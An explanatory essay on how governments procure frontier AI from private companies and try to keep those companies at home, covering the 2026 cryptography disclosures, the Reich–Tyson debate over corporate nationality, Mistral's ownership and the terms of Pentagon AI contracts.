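# How governments work with private AI companies and try to keep them at home

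## Why do governments need private AI companies?

Private companies build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and governments depend on them for a technology that affects war, espionage, cybersecurity and economic growth. Defence ministries and intelligence agencies get it through procurement, in which a public body chooses a supplier and signs a contract. Other officials test new models, decide which foreigners may buy the technology or the company behind it, and offer land, electricity or money to persuade firms to stay. The United States, Britain and China all do most of these things, in very different proportions.

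A frontier AI company trains AI models that are among the most capable in the world. The leading American examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A strategic firm is any company whose loss, sale or refusal to cooperate would weaken a state's security or economy in a way that is hard to repair. Makers of jet engines or advanced chips can be strategic firms, and a frontier AI company usually is one for its home country. The national interest is what a country as a whole needs to stay safe and prosperous. People disagree about what it includes, and politicians use the term loosely. It can differ from the interests of a company's shareholders and from what is convenient for a government agency making a request.

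### The discoveries of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, working separately and testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private and proves who sent them. The weaknesses have always existed in the mathematics itself, so the affected algorithms need to be replaced. The two companies had promptly reported their findings to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are withholding the names of the algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said that the public faces no immediate threat and that the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards, a newer set of algorithms meant to withstand a future quantum computer. Both companies still decided to move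 their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

The public had learned of the matter gradually over the preceding week. On 2 December three American bodies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The three were the White House's cyber office (ONCD), the civilian cyber-defence agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes. A day later Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse's agency had heard of it from its American partner through classified channels, and that he referred questions about who had made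 the discovery to the NSA. Britain has one of the world's most experienced code-breaking services, but it learned of the discovery after two companies and the American government.

For much of the twentieth century, intelligence agencies often had this kind of knowledge first. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, before academics published the idea in 1976, and the agency kept its work secret until 1997. The NSA knew of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of attacking ciphers, more than a decade before university researchers published it. The NSA may also have known of the flaws this time. The security researcher Soghoian (2026) raises the question in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, and no public evidence settles it. Even if the agency did know, it could no longer decide alone when others would find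 out.

The discoveries followed earlier findings. In July, researchers using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found a better attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, according to the company's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Neither attack affected systems in use. On 30 November the company described a theoretical attack on the post-quantum standards themselves, which independent cryptographers judged impractical, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). The December weaknesses are separate from these and affect cryptography that people rely on today.

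AI that can do this sort of mathematics is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. A bank can use a result to decide which algorithm to replace, and a spy agency can use the same result to identify whose traffic it may be able to read.

### Why the state does not build its own

The most obvious obstacle is cost. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan a combined $720–740 billion of capital spending for 2026. The University of Cambridge's *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025) puts the British government's AI investment at £2 billion, with up to £500 million for the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs domestic companies. The figures are not directly comparable, because the companies' total is for one year and covers all kinds of data centres, including ones that have little to do with frontier models, while the British money covers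 several years. But the gap is more than two hundredfold, and no reasonable adjustment closes it.

The US government is a harder case, because it could in principle find the money. The four companies' spending is of the same order as the US defence department's annual budget. Matching it would mean funding something like a second defence budget every year, for a technology that private investors are already paying for in the hope of selling it to everybody.

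Talent is scarce too, and governments find it hard to compete for it. Federal pay scales stop far below what frontier AI companies offer their best researchers. Many of those researchers are also foreign nationals, who would struggle to get the security clearance that secret government work requires. Large cloud companies control most of the specialised chips and the data centres that house them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from these providers, and a government laboratory would have to wait for capacity like any other customer.

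A state laboratory with enough money, staff and chips might still fall short. The Cambridge paper argues that a country cannot store AI capability for later, because models improve through deployment and real-world testing, and researchers without users lose touch with practical constraints. A state laboratory serving a few secret customers would miss most of that. The problem seems familiar to builders of me-too models, and it is probably the most lasting reason for governments to buy from private companies.

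The US government was in a different position when it built the atomic bomb through the Manhattan Project during the Second World War. The project cost about $2 billion, very roughly $30 billion in today's money, while Fitzgerald's four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Private firms took part in the project, and DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, but the US Army directed the work and the government owned the plants and their output. There was also no civilian market for plutonium to draw the engineers away. AI already had a civilian market when the state became one large customer among many.

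### Four aims, and how they collide

Governments want to use private companies' AI models, know what the models can do, deny rivals access to them, and keep the companies and their wealth at home.

Governments need private AI companies most visibly because they use their models. Rosen writes in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that reports surfaced in early 2026 that the Pentagon was relying extensively on Anthropic's Claude in its war with Iran. British hospitals, banks and government offices also increasingly rely on AI tools from outside suppliers. Governments also need to know what the models can do, since an agency may have to prepare for a capability it never buys. The December disclosures provided this information because two companies chose to report what they had found, but testing models before release is a more systematic way to get it.

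Denial ranges from restricting exports to keeping a dangerous method unpublished. Anthropic and OpenAI are doing some of this themselves by limiting access to the findings and adding safeguards meant to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

Governments want to keep AI companies at home partly for tax and jobs and partly because they fear dependence on foreign providers. A foreign provider can withdraw or alter an AI system remotely and at once, which leaves a country more exposed than if it relied on foreign physical goods. The Cambridge paper compares this to the early months of the Covid-19 pandemic, when other countries restricted exports and Britain was glad to have its own vaccine manufacturer, AstraZeneca. It also warns that without customers at home, AI companies will sell themselves to foreign owners or move to where the customers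 are. One British AI firm, Tract, closed after two years, and its founders blamed a domestic market they found small, fragmented and resistant to change.

These aims conflict, as the cryptography affair shows. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). Anthropic had been on hold since October, according to one of them, and Google's work had nearly stopped in November. The sources also said the agency was considering rules that would require US security clearances for researchers on sensitive cryptography, give the NSA a first look at significant code-breaking results, and make it harder for commercial users to use the models to attack cryptographic algorithms.

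This makes sense if the aim is to keep new attacks out of others' hands. Replacing the world's cryptography takes years (Britain aims to finish its highest-priority systems by the end of 2030), and until the work is done, anyone who steals or rediscovers a new attack could use it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to make such decisions about code-breaking research.

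These restrictions work against the aim of keeping the leading companies strong and at home. One source complained that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, at a time when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. That comparison overstates the damage, since the pause affected one line of research, not model development in general. The clearance rule might do more lasting harm. American AI companies employ experts from all over the world, and the government could classify the work of some non-American cryptographers and forbid them to read it. That would give them a good reason to work in another country. Soghoian, whom Reuters also interviewed, thinks the whole effort will fail because foreign companies will do the research that Americans are forbidden to do.

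Parts of this account are still disputed. The NSA did not respond to Reuters, but two days later *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the agency disputed the claim that it had asked for a pause. The New York Times had also traced the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic to the NSA. The two companies' joint statement cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which suggests that someone had proposed slowing research. Reuters could not establish whether the proposed rules would be binding or which agency would enforce them.

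### What the companies want in return

The most obvious benefit of direct government contracts to AI companies is revenue, though the contracts are small compared with what the companies spend. Anthropic's Pentagon contract of July 2025 was worth $200 million. A government is also a valuable customer because it is unlikely to go bankrupt, tends to stay for years, and reassures other buyers and investors by being a customer. Investors have needed some reassurance. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that, at the end of October 2026, worries about AI spending helped to take about $1 trillion off the value of the Nasdaq 100, an index of large technology shares.

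Companies also need sites for their computers and electricity to run them. Money alone does not secure these quickly, because the state grants planning permission and influences who gets connected to the grid. Britain offers "AI Growth Zones", where the government promises data-centre builders easier planning and better access to power. When Britain and the United States signed a technology agreement in September 2025, Microsoft announced £22 billion of investment in infrastructure and Google committed £5 billion. The Cambridge authors welcome the capacity but ask whether it will deepen British dependence on American firms.

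American AI companies have so far got much of what they could hope for on rules. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point safety commitment with the White House, built around independent audits and internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the result as a continuation of self-regulation. The government expects something in return. Caputo and colleagues report that in December the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, reminded the companies of what they had promised and called their cooperation with the government essential to both "America's commercial leadership and our national security".

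Protection from espionage is what companies can least provide for themselves. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, and a thief who copies it gets the model without the cost of developing it. A company can hire guards and security engineers, but it cannot run agents abroad or read a hostile intelligence service's traffic to learn that a theft is coming. The NSA can, and it now has a Super Intelligence Security Center inside the office through which it works with private industry ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for advanced AI). The interests of company and state are closest here, although a company that accepts such help also lets an intelligence agency see much of its business.

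### Project Maven and the change in company attitudes

This exchange works only if the company, and to some extent its staff, is willing. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out objects such as vehicles in drone footage that analysts had no time to watch. Google supplied some of the technology. When the company's role became widely known in early 2018, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to leave the project, and about a dozen resigned. That June Google told staff it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Pichai then published a set of AI principles that ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that violates international norms. The Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers.

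The companies have since become much more willing to work with the military. OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its usage policy in January 2024, and Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. In 2026 OpenAI accepted a Pentagon clause allowing use of its models for any lawful purpose, along with negotiated safeguards that reportedly restrict mass domestic surveillance and bar the models from directing fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused such a clause, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk in March 2026, but even Anthropic had been a willing military supplier and objected to two particular uses. Competition with China and the need for income probably explain much of the shift, though the companies would add that the models have become too important to national defence for them to stand aside. Between 2018 and 2026 the argument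 shifted from whether to work for the military at all to the terms of that work. The public cannot read OpenAI's terms because, as Rosen points out, nobody has released the contract.

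## What makes an AI company domestic?

Governments bargain most easily with companies they can tax, summon and restrict, so officials care whether an AI company is "theirs". That can depend on where it does its research, where it has its headquarters, who owns it and where its founders are from. These usually involve the same country, but there are exceptions. DeepMind does much of its research in London but belongs to Google, a US company. Manus, which makes AI agents, had Chinese founders and a Singapore headquarters when Meta agreed to buy it.

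How domestic a company is depends on how much of its decision-making, ownership, staff and technology is in one country, and whether its legal seat is there too. The University of Cambridge paper similarly divides a whole country's AI into layers, from research and data through hardware and models to applications, and suggests asking which layers give strategic advantage. A single company can be assessed in the same way, by asking what each layer lets a government do.

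### Eight layers and the powers that come with them

A company's legal seat is the country where it is registered. That country's law sets the directors' duties and usually lets the government tax the company. The United States treats a company formed there as American wherever its managers work, while Britain also taxes foreign-registered companies if their central management and control is in Britain. Multinationals can often book profits elsewhere, so the seat may bring in less tax than expected. The seat matters more for court orders. Since the CLOUD Act of 2018, an American warrant can require a provider under American jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the server is in another country.

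A government has influence over a company whose headquarters and decision-makers are in its country, much of it informal. A minister can ask a chief executive who lives nearby to meet at short notice. A court can compel testimony, and some states can stop an executive from leaving the country.

The people who own most of a company may not control it, because a founder can sell most of the shares and keep most of the votes through a special class of share. Profits are divided according to shares, while whoever holds most of the votes can choose the board and decide whether to accept a takeover. The home government has little direct power over either unless it is a shareholder itself, though many countries can block a foreign purchase on security grounds. A foreign owner's government can also pressure the owner.

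Founders' nationality matters least in law. Citizenship gives a state some power over a person (the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live), but a company does not acquire its founder's citizenship. Politicians still emphasize founders' nationality, perhaps because they are concerned about loyalty.

Research staff pay income tax where they live, and foreigners among them need that country's permission to stay. American export rules also treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, even when it happens inside the United States. Export law can also cover a model's weights (the file of numbers that training produces), the company's code and its other intellectual property.

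A government's power over an AI company based in its country can affect customers abroad. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after officials had reportedly found ways around the safeguards, according to Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, including Americans, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Customers in London lost access even though Anthropic had an office there. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

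A data centre is the hardest layer to move at short notice. The host government can send in the police, cut the electricity or, under emergency laws, order the operator to serve public customers first. Running somebody else's model on the machines would be harder for the government than shutting them down, because the weights may be encrypted and the engineers may be abroad.

When a company lists its shares on a stock exchange, the local regulator gains the power to demand accounts and suspend trading. But a company can list in New York and keep everything else in Paris, so a listing is poor evidence of who controls the company.

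### Reich against Tyson

Economists argued about most of this in the early 1990s. In 1990 Robert Reich, then at Harvard, published *Who Is Us?* in the Harvard Business Review. He compared two imaginary firms. Corporation A has American headquarters and owners but does most of its research, design and complex manufacturing abroad. Corporation B has foreign headquarters and owners but does much of that work in the United States. Reich thought B mattered more to Americans, because their standard of living depends on what they can do, and the profits of American-owned companies are a poor guide to that. The economist Laura Tyson replied in *They Are Not Us*, published in The American Prospect in 1991.

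Tyson accepted the distinction but doubted that many such firms existed. In 1988 American multinationals still had 78 per cent of their assets and 74 per cent of their employees at home, and both shares had risen since 1977. American companies spent only 8.6 per cent of their research budgets abroad, a slightly smaller share than in 1980. The share of the top 1,000 American firms with a foreign director also fell, from 17 per cent in 1982 to 12 per cent in 1990.

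In a 1991 reply in The American Prospect, Reich called these figures circular, arguing that statisticians count a firm as a US multinational because most of its business is in the United States. He was wrong about the definition, which requires only that an American parent own at least a tenth of a foreign business. His better objection was that many purely domestic firms had begun to expand abroad between 1977 and 1988, and adding them to the figures would raise the average home share even if older multinationals were moving work out. He also noted that American firms raised their research spending by 33 per cent abroad and 6 per cent at home between 1986 and 1988.

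Tyson's stronger argument was about dependence. Six Japanese companies dominated the supply of DRAMs, the memory chips in nearly all electronic products, and also made computers. She wrote that there was compelling evidence that they had used this control against American and European computer makers when chips ran short in 1987 and 1988. A Texas Instruments factory in Japan might therefore do more for competition than a Fujitsu factory in the United States. Reich replied that American companies try to monopolise markets too, and that competition law should deal with any company that does.

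They also disagreed about public research money. Reich would have given it to any company that used the results in America, and he cited Jessi, a European chip research programme that had just admitted IBM. But he also mentioned that Jessi was reconsidering the membership of ICL, a British computer maker, because Fujitsu had bought it. Reich attributed this to caution about a Japanese cartel. It seems to support Tyson's view at least as much, since Jessi was reacting to a change of owner.

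On defence, Tyson and Reich were closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Tyson held that foreign suppliers would never be quite interchangeable with domestic ones, but she conceded that control of production sometimes matters more than ownership. A state could require foreign suppliers to keep laboratories in the country and staff them with citizens, or to license their technology to a domestic producer. Reich agreed with most of this and wanted to hold American companies to the same rules.

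The magazine returned to both of them in 2005. Tyson (2005) reported that American multinationals still did 77 per cent of their production at home in 2001. Reich thought he had understated his prediction, and noted that 48 per cent of American imports came from American companies' operations abroad. Both figures can be true because they measure different things. Reich admitted one mistake that matters for any country relying on his argument. He had wanted the government to invest in workers because companies would not, but companies that needed American workers less used their influence to cut taxes, and the investment never came.

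### Which premises hold for AI?

Reich's case depends on the idea that money moves between countries while people mostly stay. Mistral AI, a Paris company founded in 2023 and the nearest thing the European Union has to a frontier AI company, is good evidence for it. One of its three founders came from DeepMind and the other two from Meta, as The Decoder noted. All three had worked in those companies' Paris laboratories, so American owners had paid to develop the people who then started a French competitor.

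Leading AI researchers, however, are more mobile than the workforce Reich had in mind. There are few of them, rival companies compete across borders to hire them, and most could do the same job in California. Their wages also matter less than factory wages did, because frontier companies spend so much of their money on chips and data centres. A country that has the researchers but not the shareholders gets salaries and know-how, while the gain in the company's value goes abroad.

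The ease of copying AI models weakens Reich's case further. A foreign owner who closed a chip factory in 1991 had to ship the machines and train a new workforce to resume production elsewhere. A foreign owner of an AI laboratory can copy the weights and code to servers in its own country in an afternoon and keep selling the model after closing the laboratory. The engineers left behind would know how to build another model but would need a great deal of computing power to do it.

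Tyson's worry about memory chips applies more strongly to rented computing power. Nvidia supplies most of the advanced chips, and some of the American cloud companies that rent them out also sell AI models that compete with their customers' models. Competition law is slow, and it does not help when the supplier's own government imposes the cut-off, as it did in June. Neither writer said much about that danger outside arms production, and Tyson explicitly limited her security argument to the military. Because AI has both civilian and military uses, an exception for military goods could now cover most of what a frontier company sells.

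A rule about where the work happens would also be easier to evade. In 1989 the European Community began to assign a chip's origin by where its maker carried out "diffusion", a manufacturing step that forms the circuit in the silicon. Tyson and Reich both misread the word as meaning the spread of know-how, but the rule did prompt Japanese and American firms to plan factories in Europe, as Tyson reported. An AI company could satisfy a similar rule about training by renting a European data centre for a few months and taking the weights home.

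The exception is open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A user who has a copy can keep running it no matter who buys the developer. Ownership matters again only when that user wants the next model.

### Mistral, layer by layer

Mistral shows that a company almost everyone calls French can have investors from several countries. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. South Korea's Samsung led the round, with the European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund as co-leader, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*. Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* lists 23 investors in the round, including Nvidia, BlackRock, several American venture capital funds, the French public investment bank Bpifrance and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg. Boero (2026), in *Mistral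 AI est-elle encore une entreprise française ?*, asked whether the company is still French.

The foreign stakes are smaller than they appear from the headlines. At that valuation, €3 billion buys about 14 per cent of the company, split among the 23 investors. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML had become the main shareholder a year earlier, when it paid €1.3 billion for 11 per cent and a seat on the strategic committee (Invezz, 2025). The new shares would have diluted ASML's stake to a little over 9 per cent if it had bought none, but it took part again. Mistral's announcement doesn't list individual stakes or voting rights, and the voting rights would determine who could sell the company.

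Mistral is changing where it gets its computing power. In 2024 it agreed to use Microsoft's cloud for training. By July 2026 it was investing heavily in European data centres and aiming for a stock market listing, according to 24matins' *Mistral AI accélère sur l'IA d'entreprise et la souveraineté européenne* (2026). Its own data centres still need chips, and Nvidia is both a chip supplier to Mistral and an investor in it.

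| Layer | Mistral in late 2026 | How French? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal seat | Registered in France | Fully |
| Headquarters and decisions | Paris, under co-founder Arthur Mensch; ASML gained a committee seat in 2025 | Mostly |
| Ownership and votes | European, American and Asian investors; split of votes not public | Mixed |
| Founders' nationality | Three French founders | Fully |
| Research staff | Main base in Paris; other offices include London and New York | Mostly |
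| Weights and other intellectual property | A French company holds the rights; anyone can download the open models | French in law, everywhere in practice |
| Data centres | Growing European capacity; history of renting from an American cloud; American-designed chips | Partly |
| Stock exchange | Unlisted, with plans to list | Undecided |

Averaging these would be meaningless. Mistral would look French to a French tax official, who would consider mainly its seat, headquarters and staff, but fairly international to an investor asking who would profit if its value rose tenfold.

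A hospital or ministry that fears an American cut-off can run a downloaded Mistral model on its own machines, where neither Washington nor Mistral can switch it off remotely. Mistral defines sovereignty with such customers in mind, as data that stays inside the organisation, models the customer can control, private computing power, and systems the customer can audit. Mistral could meet all four requirements under Korean or American ownership. But it needs more advanced chips to train its next model, and American export law applies to those chips.

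France has a domestic AI company in Mistral, but its models can't match the best American ones, which is a particular problem for a defence planner who wants a frontier company at home. According to *Qu'est-il advenu de la startup française Mistral AI ?* (2026), Mistral has lost ground to American and Chinese rivals because it lacks computing power and money, and it now earns part of its income by offering customers a sovereign alternative.

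That shortage makes it hard to secure every layer at once. If France had barred foreign investors from Mistral, more of the shares would have stayed at home, but the company would have had less computing power, and some of its researchers would probably have left for places with more. Mistral's open weights protect its customers, but they also mean France cannot deny those models to a rival. The American order of June kept two models from foreigners and gave every foreign customer a reason to look for another supplier.

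Britain has done most to secure staff and offices. Its Sovereign AI Unit has signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI, Cohere and Nvidia, partly to expand their British operations. Expansion may bring the kind of skilled jobs Reich valued, but the companies' headquarters remain in North America. The memoranda are also non-binding, so Britain could not enforce them if a company closed its London office.

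## How do defence ministries and intelligence agencies buy frontier AI?

A ministry that wants to rely on a model in a war needs a binding contract, and the contract has to deal with some unusual problems. The product changes every few months, and the seller often goes on running it after the sale. In 2025 neither the generals nor the companies knew quite what it would be good for. Most of the public evidence on how such contracts work is American, because a lawsuit and a public quarrel have brought some of the Pentagon's papers into the open. (The Pentagon, the US defence department, now calls itself the Department of War.)

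### From a vague need to a contract

A military purchase usually starts with a specific written requirement, such as a truck that can carry five tonnes across mud. The Pentagon's first large purchase of frontier AI started with a broader aim. In July 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each, for "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a chain of tasks. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), based on more than 400 pages that the outlet sued to obtain, quotes the aim as improving "military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", which could cover almost any military use.

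The companies therefore help the Pentagon work out what it needs. Under all four agreements, the Pentagon may brief the companies on its missions and the threats it faces, and give them datasets for testing models on military tasks. The companies comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, join simulated crises and forecast the risks of their own next models. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that this last task is a conflict of interest. The companies know most about what is coming, so the Pentagon should ask them, but it has little reason to let them assess their own models. When DefenseScoop asked the CDAO whether anyone had vetted the four models before the awards, the office did not give a clear answer.

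The legal form was an "other transaction" agreement. Most American government purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a long rulebook on competition, pricing and accounting. In 1958 Congress gave NASA the power to make "other transactions", and it later extended that power to the Pentagon. Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes the prototype version as a binding agreement that pays for research and new technology without all the regulations of an ordinary contract. A software company can negotiate who owns the results and doesn't need to rebuild its accounts to suit government auditors. If the government held a competition for the prototype and the prototype succeeds, it can award a production contract without another competition, so a small agreement may be worth much more to a company than its initial payments.

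The Pentagon could spend up to $200 million under its agreement with OpenAI, but it legally committed only $1,999,998 at signing, according to HigherGov, a website that republishes federal contract data. HigherGov lists the same amount for Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase LLC, apparently the company through which xAI signed. That makes about $8 million out of a possible $800 million. By March 2026 the Pentagon had extended OpenAI's agreement by a year and raised its recorded value by one dollar. These records may omit classified orders or money from other budgets, so they don't prove that the companies earned no more. But a contract's ceiling is a poor guide to spending. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* reports that, across federal AI contracts, agencies had committed $675 million by the 2024 count, against a potential $4.6 billion.

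The four companies then compete for individual jobs, called task orders, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025). Other parts of the military buy separately. In October 2025, US Cyber Command signed a $3.5 million agreement with OpenAI for training on its AI platform. HigherGov shows the agreement as fully funded, which makes it larger than the first payment under the better-known $200 million contract.

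### The firm in the middle

Soldiers often use frontier models through another company's software. *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) explains that Anthropic reached the Pentagon's classified systems before its rivals because it had integrated its models with software from Palantir, a data analytics company already approved for secret work. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project that Google left in 2018, gathers data from many military sources. It can also send a user's question to a model and display the answer. Until February 2026, the Pentagon and other security agencies used Claude for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026).

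This suits both companies. Anthropic gets the use of Palantir's accredited networks, cleared staff and customers, which would take it years to build up, and Palantir gets a better product without training a frontier model. Palantir also has the stronger position, because it can replace the model without changing the interface soldiers use.

Intelligence agencies also get AI models through cloud companies. In 2020 the CIA chose Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM to supply cloud computing to American intelligence agencies. Analysts can use a model hosted on one of those clouds without their agency having to build a new data centre. The agencies rarely publish what they order.

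Direct deals threaten these go-betweens. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole federal government, agreed to take OpenAI's and Anthropic's products for $1 a year. Ask Sage, whose software gives the US Army access to models from several companies, lodged a protest, as Wakeman (2025) reported in *Protest hits GSA's $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic*. The company alleged that the deals broke rules on security, pricing and competition and would lead to lock-in, where a customer finds it too costly to leave. Ask Sage had a commercial interest in protesting, since few agencies will pay a go-between for something they can get almost free. It still had a point about lock-in, because an agency that builds its work around a $1 model will have little bargaining power when the price goes up.

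### Getting a model onto a secret network

The Pentagon sorts its networks by "impact level". Level 6 holds information classified up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), and Level 7 holds more sensitive material. Before a model can run on any of these networks, security officials test it and issue an authorisation to operate. The engineers who install and repair it need security clearances.

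Deploying frontier AI takes time, even on unclassified systems. On 9 February 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT was coming to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform (*Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026). In June, OpenAI said it would debut in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*, 2026). It arrived on 31 August after months of security testing (Tucker, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026). xAI's Grok joined the platform at the same time.

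In a memorandum of 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026), Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had told the CDAO to get new models to users within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is how reliably a model does what people intend). ChatGPT still took nearly seven months from announcement to arrival, so either the testers resisted the pressure or the process is slow for reasons an order can't fix.

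One official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that they could do as much in 20 minutes at home with a private Claude subscription as in four hours on government systems. The official also complained of being unable to build agents on GenAI.mil, although the Pentagon had said in May that its staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of them there. The official and the Pentagon may have meant different things by "agent".

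Who can see how a model is used depends mostly on where it runs. A company that hosts its own model in a cloud can put filters on the traffic and have security-cleared staff review what the filters catch. If it instead hands over the weights to run on the customer's machines, it sees only what the customer chooses to show it. When the sale goes through an intermediary, the intermediary may hold the records. The Intercept reported that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asked whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

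### What "any lawful use" means

An AI company can restrict how a military customer uses its model through the contract or the product. In the product, it can train the model to refuse certain requests, add filters that block them, or keep the model off the hardware that a forbidden use would need. A usage policy, the company's statement of what its models may not be used for, binds a customer only if the contract refers to it. In June 2025, OpenAI announced that every use under its new Pentagon award had to follow its usage policies.

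Hegseth's January memorandum ended that arrangement. It called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Defense One (2026) explained that a use of AI would then only have to meet the legal standard that applies to force in general.

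There is a reasonable case for a clause that allows any lawful use. A company that sells fighter jets does not choose their targets, and a commander can't stop mid-operation to ask a supplier whether the terms of service cover it. Elected governments, not software firms, answer for what their armies do. But the law leaves a lot open. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out that no statute forbids lethal autonomous weapons and that the Pentagon already buys large commercial datasets containing personal information about Americans. The main limit on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but this is the Pentagon's own policy and the Pentagon can rewrite it. A presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, now requires Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *National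 Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. The clause therefore lets the Pentagon change some of the limits on its use of AI after signing the contract.

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon named eight suppliers for its classified Level 6 and 7 networks: SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* gives the purpose as "lawful operational use" and commits the department to avoiding dependence on any one vendor. Anthropic, which had refused the lawful-use clause, was not included. Warren asked why Reflection was included when it had not yet released a model to the public.

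Warren also asked whether the eight contracts were identical. Outsiders know only parts of them. Google's contract contains a provision on safety settings and filters that the government can invoke on request, and its language resembles that of the OpenAI and xAI deals, according to Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*. Google says nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher, replied that the company "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

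### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its deal for classified networks on 27 February 2026, the day Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk. OpenAI's chief executive later called the deal rushed. The full contract is still secret, but the company's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes several clauses and names three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

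The clauses are narrower than the red lines. The contract allows "all lawful purposes" and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The ban on high-stakes decisions likewise covers only decisions that already need a human's approval. OpenAI responds that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change would not loosen it. But in the published text, only the reference to Directive 3000.09 is dated, and that sentence is about testing, not human control. The unpublished parts may settle this, but readers can't verify OpenAI's claim from the excerpts.

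After criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon tightened the surveillance terms on 2 March. The new language forbids using the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance of Americans, and explicitly covers deliberate tracking with personal data bought from commercial brokers. Purchased data is only one example of what the clause forbids, so the commentary *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth calls Claude a security risk* (2026) seems to misread it in concluding that other kinds of data are presumably allowed. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" do weaken the ban, because a programme aimed at foreigners can collect data on many Americans by accident, and the clause doesn't clearly stop the Pentagon from searching that data. The clause also gives foreigners no protection.

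OpenAI also reported that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, will not use its services without a new agreement. This would be a substantial limit, because the NSA does most of the surveillance. However, OpenAI says the Pentagon "affirmed" this limit, and it does not appear in the added language that the company quotes.

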